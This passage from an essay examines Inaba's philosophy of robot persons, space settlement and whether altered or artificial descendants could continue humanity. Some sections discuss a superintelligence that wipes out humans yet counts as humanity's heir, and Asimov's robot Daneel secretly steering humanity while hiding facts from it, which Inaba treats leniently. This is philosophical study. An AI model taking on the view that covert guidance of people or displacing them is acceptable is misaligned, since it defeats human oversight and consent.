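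Another part of Inaba's argument applies to the altered humans. He says that making a robot person for a job raises almost the same problem as redesigning a human for one. Altering somebody already alive requires at least informed consent, and altering people genetically before birth is far harder to justify, perhaps impossible. The planners' best defence is that the alternative was extinction. That might excuse giving people a tolerance for poison, but not hiding from their descendants what clean air would do to them.

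### Working animals and free robots

Inaba doubts that factories will ever make robot persons in large numbers, because people who want a child will have one or adopt one. He expects most autonomous robots to resemble sheepdogs, able to work on their own but not to act as anyone's legal agent or take the blame for a mistake. He thinks these may be the harder moral case, since a robot person would have a person's rights and a tool would have none. For the robots in between, he suggests an ethics of care and training that draws on animal ethics. Modern law classes nearly everything as either a person or a thing, but people have always lived with creatures that are neither. The insects of the Sea of Corruption would belong among these creatures, apart from the Ohmu, which can think.

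If robot persons were freed, they would also need to earn a living. In Egan's *Permutation City*, scanned humans who live on as software depend on investments they made before death, because even the richest of them run at less than a tenth of human speed and cannot compete for work. Faster ones could process information for people with bodies, or staff theme parks in virtual reality, and pay for their own computers. Inaba thinks free robots and software people could support themselves this way. But they would probably come to outnumber natural humans and outdo them at everything. According to economic theory, humans would still have a comparative advantage in something, meaning the work at which they were least far behind. Inaba ends the article by asking what that work would be, and does not answer.

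## Would artificial successors count as the survival of humanity?

Inaba came to the question of successors through space travel. In *Uchū rinrigaku nyūmon* ("An Introduction to Space Ethics: Do AIs Dream of Space Colonies?", 2016), he considered whether people would have good reason to settle beyond the earth. He assumed that life on earth would stay fairly stable under capitalism and liberal politics, so settlers would have to go voluntarily or as part of a lawful public project. In a later summary of the book, he said he was sceptical that people would have good reason to go under those conditions.

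His reasons were mostly physical and economic. Space is too harsh for unmodified humans, and building large habitats or terraforming another planet (changing it until people can live there) would take too much labour and time. He also thought settlement was a poor answer to pollution or scarce resources, because conservation on earth is cheaper and more certain. Science and mining would still justify some activity in space, but Inaba expected intelligent machines to do most of it.

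In a later article that restates the argument, Inaba compares the likely human bases in space with polar stations and oil rigs, which do not grow into towns. Settlers would also give up instant contact with everyone else. He observes that since the industrial revolution the advantages of living close together have outweighed the reasons for spreading out, and the internet hasn't really changed this. Even if emigration became common, most people would probably stay near the earth and moon, where signals arrive within seconds.

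The 2016 book allowed for an exception in which humans who had altered their bodies to suit space, or autonomous machines, might choose to go to space even if they lived in a liberal society. Inaba's later article spells out a vicious circle in the book's argument. Large-scale settlement needs many such beings to exist already as ordinary members of society, but a free society would produce them in large numbers only if there were a demand for them, and he could hardly think of any demand besides space settlement itself. In *Nausicaä*, which he does not mention in the article, the poisoned earth created the demand because people needed altered bodies to stay alive.

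Hirotsugu Oba, reviewing the book in 2018 for the journal *Shakai to Rinri* ("Society and Ethics"), admired its range and the way it connected space development with artificial intelligence. He found it too narrow for an introduction, because nearly all of it is about settlement. He mainly doubted its liberal premise. Liberal states also depend on nationalism, which he thought had done more than liberalism to drive space development. Liberalism restrains governments but leaves private enthusiasts free to go, and companies were already making plans. It also might not last on a ship where anyone could kill everyone by making a hole in the hull, because people there might not keep the rights they have on earth.

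The point about private ventures weakens Inaba's claim only a little, because the claim was about large numbers of ordinary people and he never denied that a few adventurers might go. He has since moved closer to Oba, suggesting in a 2022 paper on global disasters that colonies are most likely to appear piecemeal, as communities and businesses pursue their own interests. The shelf-life objection matters more to the question of successors. Oba adds that ethics may be a product of evolution, so travellers in a new environment, perhaps AIs superior to humans, might not keep the ethics of the society that sent them.

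### A reason to leave, and a reason left out

*Ginga teikoku wa hitsuyō ka?* ("Do We Need a Galactic Empire?", 2019) added the reservation that communication networks might one day support a society with surveillance so strict that some people would want to escape it. A colony too far away for instant two-way contact could then be a refuge, and the communication delay, previously a reason against settlement, would be its main attraction. Settlement would still be expensive and conditions harsh, and distance would protect settlers only from rulers on earth. Whoever controlled the air supply in a small colony could be a worse tyrant than those rulers.

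The reservation Inaba thought more important was that his scepticism about settlement might no longer hold if society came to include many altered humans, or non-biological "humans" descended from AI.

In both books, Inaba deliberately ignored the most popular argument for settling space, that it would protect humanity from extinction. He wanted to find out what a liberal society could justify in ordinary circumstances, and he thought the argument was too powerful, since avoiding extinction might seem to justify almost anything. The Crypt of Shuwa's plan is a good example of what worried him, though he was not writing about the Crypt.

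### What has to continue

In his research note *How to deal with Intergenerational Ethics* (2021), Inaba asks what would count as extinction before asking how to prevent it. He finds the first question harder than it looks.

Inaba starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk". According to Inaba, Bostrom's real fear is that humanity will fail to become posthuman, and his underlying goal is for individuals to live as long as possible, ideally forever. Inaba considers this eccentric but at least clear. His reading is rather uncharitable, because Bostrom's 2002 definition covers the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and drastic, permanent damage to its potential, and neither depends on anyone becoming immortal.

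Inaba then distinguishes views about future generations by what matters in each. On one common-sense view, only individuals matter, and looking after them is enough to look after humanity. On another, humanity matters too, because people can become human only in a society that raises them. Inaba assigns this second view to Hans Jonas, the German philosopher of technology. Jonas held that future people have no rights because they do not exist yet, but that we have a duty to the idea of humanity. On a totalitarian view, only the species would matter, and Inaba thinks hardly anyone would openly defend this today.

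Even someone who cares only about individuals has to know which individuals to include. Our distant ancestors include creatures we would no longer call our fellows, and our distant descendants may too. One answer is to include only descendants who keep what we now value. For Bostrom, what we value seems to include consciousness, which neither evolution nor technology is certain to preserve.

Inaba replies that we do not know well enough what we value or what is essential to being human. He uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's idea that a thing's essence is whatever it has in every possible world where it exists. We look for that essence by imagining the thing without one feature after another, so much of it remains unknown. People can correct their mistakes about most natural objects over time, but mistakes about humanity are more dangerous because people act on them and may damage humanity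 itself, as the history of eugenics shows.

Inaba first tries a modest solution, comparing humanity to a heap of sand. Nobody can say exactly how many grains make a heap, but anyone can see whether it is shrinking. Biologists can likewise judge that a population is heading for extinction without specifying the number at which it is lost. For humanity, he suggests a measure that includes wellbeing, such as population multiplied by average happiness. This would show whether humanity was in danger, but not whether a robot should count as part of humanity.

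His other solution adapts the work of the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that no unchanging self lasts from birth to death, and that what matters in survival is a set of shorter links between mental states, which he called relation R. Inaba looks for a similar link between generations. He rejects biological parenthood as that link and chooses the passing down of culture and knowledge, together with the care older generations give younger ones. He calls this link Q, and the whole chain of such links J.

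| | One person | Humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Local link | R: psychological connections between mental states | Q: inheritance of culture and knowledge, and care for the next generation |
| Whole chain | I: all the states that R joins together | J: all the generations that Q joins together |
| Anything besides the chain | Perhaps a continuous first-person point of view | Nothing |

The last row rests on a thought experiment from the philosopher Hitoshi Nagai. Surgeons replace all of a patient's memories with another person's while he stays awake, and he ends up believing he is that person. R has broken, but a single stream of experience may have continued through the operation. Humanity has no such stream. Even if everyone merged into a collective mind, that mind would begin only at the merger, and it would be no concern of the people who lived before it.

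Inaba therefore calls humanity a kind of artefact, or a project. A person can live without a plan because the body and consciousness usually carry on by themselves, but humanity has nothing comparable to sustain it. Its own activities now endanger it, and science has revealed natural dangers such as asteroid collisions. So people have to pursue its survival deliberately, with at least a loose plan. Inaba doesn't want to mobilise everyone behind a single scheme. He regards survival as a minimum condition for free lives in each generation, not as the highest good.

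On this account, survival matters to the people who live in the chain, since the chain itself has no mind and cannot benefit. But later people cannot take part in the decisions that shape their lives. Inaba stresses that people always decide in the present, and that different decisions lead to different future people. He expects to conclude that the living should compare whole futures and choose the one in which humanity, from now on, would flourish most. Fairness between generations within a single plan would come second. He admits that one generation might then impose its own narrow ideas on the others, and he does not remove this risk.

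Altered and artificial descendants can therefore qualify. Until now Q has held only between humans born in the usual way, so biological reproduction has had to come first. Over a very long time, humanity's successors might be organisms too different to breed with present humans, or machines without DNA. If they inherited human knowledge and values, they would continue the project. Inaba does not insist that this will happen, and allows that the project may turn out to be only the continued flourishing of biological humans. He leaves for later work the question of whether the project should be more like keeping a state or company going, or more like saving an endangered species.

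### A destroyer as an heir

Inaba goes further in an article mainly about the risks of contacting extraterrestrial intelligence, the same one that describes the vicious circle. He argues that such contact looks harder than it is because people imagine an unchanging humanity facing something wholly alien. Our descendants in a thousand or ten thousand years will be partly alien to us too, so they differ from extraterrestrials in degree. He then suggests, in a rhetorical question, that a superintelligence made by humans would be the heir to our culture and knowledge even if it wiped out biological humanity.

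An artificial successor might well count as humanity's heir even if it killed the people who lovingly raised it, because Q requires older generations to care for younger ones but does not require care in return. Inheriting knowledge does not seem to be enough to count as the next generation. A language model trained on a large share of human writing already holds much of the culture, and few people would call it that. A successor might also keep every book but have no experiences. Inaba saw that danger when he discussed Bostrom, but Q does not clearly exclude it. His criterion is more useful for deciding whether humanity has continued than for deciding whether anyone should welcome the result.

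The article also gives a reason to resist such a successor. Inaba hopes that humanity will branch into many different groups, biological and mechanical, that live far apart but keep sharing knowledge. If a disaster destroyed one group, the others would survive and could learn from it. Living with each other's differences would also prepare them for meeting real aliens. A superintelligence that killed everybody else would end this variety.

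The disasters paper, which Inaba developed from a trial lecture for university applicants, explains what such branches could save. Moving billions of people off the earth could take a century, so colonies would be useless as an emergency shelter. But even a colony of at most about a million people could keep a copy of human knowledge, including genetic information about other species. Inaba thinks it is easiest to understand humanity's survival as the survival of some community, somewhere, that still lives by what people have learned. Funding such a colony would be difficult because hardly anyone expects to need one in their lifetime, and humanity as a whole cannot yet make decisions.

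### Guardians who stay hidden

If survival is a project, someone may try to run it in secret. In *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, Inaba (2023) considers this possibility through Asimov's late novels. The robots find that their service makes people weak, so they withdraw from human society. But they cannot accept the risk that humans will die out, so one of them, Daneel, secretly watches over humanity for 20,000 years and intervenes when he thinks it necessary.

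By this time Asimov's robots can learn, reflect and suffer, and Inaba regards them as "another sort of 'humanity.'" He calls the saga self-deceptive because the humans in it are already virtually posthuman and the robots conceal this from them. He doesn't object to robots as leaders, and writes that if they had become creative, even the decline of biological humans under their rule would pose no serious problem. This view fits the research note, though he says little about how the declining humans would feel.

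Daneel eventually wants to merge all human minds into one, called Galaxia, because his duty is to protect humanity and a single mind would be easier to define. He leaves the choice to a man named Trevize, who agrees because humans may someday have to compete with intelligent beings from other galaxies. Inaba finds a better argument in Parfit. If persons consist of smaller pieces of consciousness, a merger might preserve all the pieces and all their happiness.

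Inaba still rejects merging minds into one, and thinks he can do so without appealing to the dignity of the individual. He argues that a large and varied population makes more discoveries and creates more culture, which makes people happier in the long run. That is a sensible reason, but it would fail if the merged mind proved more inventive than the separate ones. Inaba also points out that the speed of light rules out a single mind across a galaxy. At most one planet could merge, and people who disliked the idea could leave for space.

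Daneel and the Crypt have much in common, though Inaba does not compare them. Both keep their plans secret and eventually ask a single visitor to decide humanity's future. Trevize accepts and Nausicaä refuses, both without consulting anyone else. The main difference is that Daneel protects people who already exist, while the Crypt treats the living as a stopgap for the beings in its eggs. Daneel can also learn, whereas Nausicaä objects that the Crypt's guardian cannot change.

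Applying Inaba's criterion to the Crypt would not settle the dispute. The altered humans and the beings in the eggs could both be heirs of the old civilisation, so humanity would continue if either survived. The altered humans have the stronger claim to be part of the chain now, since they are already raising and teaching children. But when Nausicaä destroyed the archive, she also destroyed much of what they could have inherited.

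Inaba's own position is closer to a hidden guardian's than a reader of *Nausicaä* might expect. In a note to the disasters paper, he says he would accept some people selfishly breaking ranks to save themselves, as long as somebody preserved the seeds of civilisation. He thinks this is more reliable than waiting for a legitimate world government to act. He compares this attitude to that of an ecologist, a breeder, or the "pastor" described by the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who tends a flock from outside. Such a person may have little power, but does not insist on persuading others as equals. The word "pastor" recalls the "Sadness of the Pastor" in Inaba's 1996 book, although he does not make the connection. Letting some people leave is a much milder policy than the Crypt's, because those who stay can go on living as they choose.
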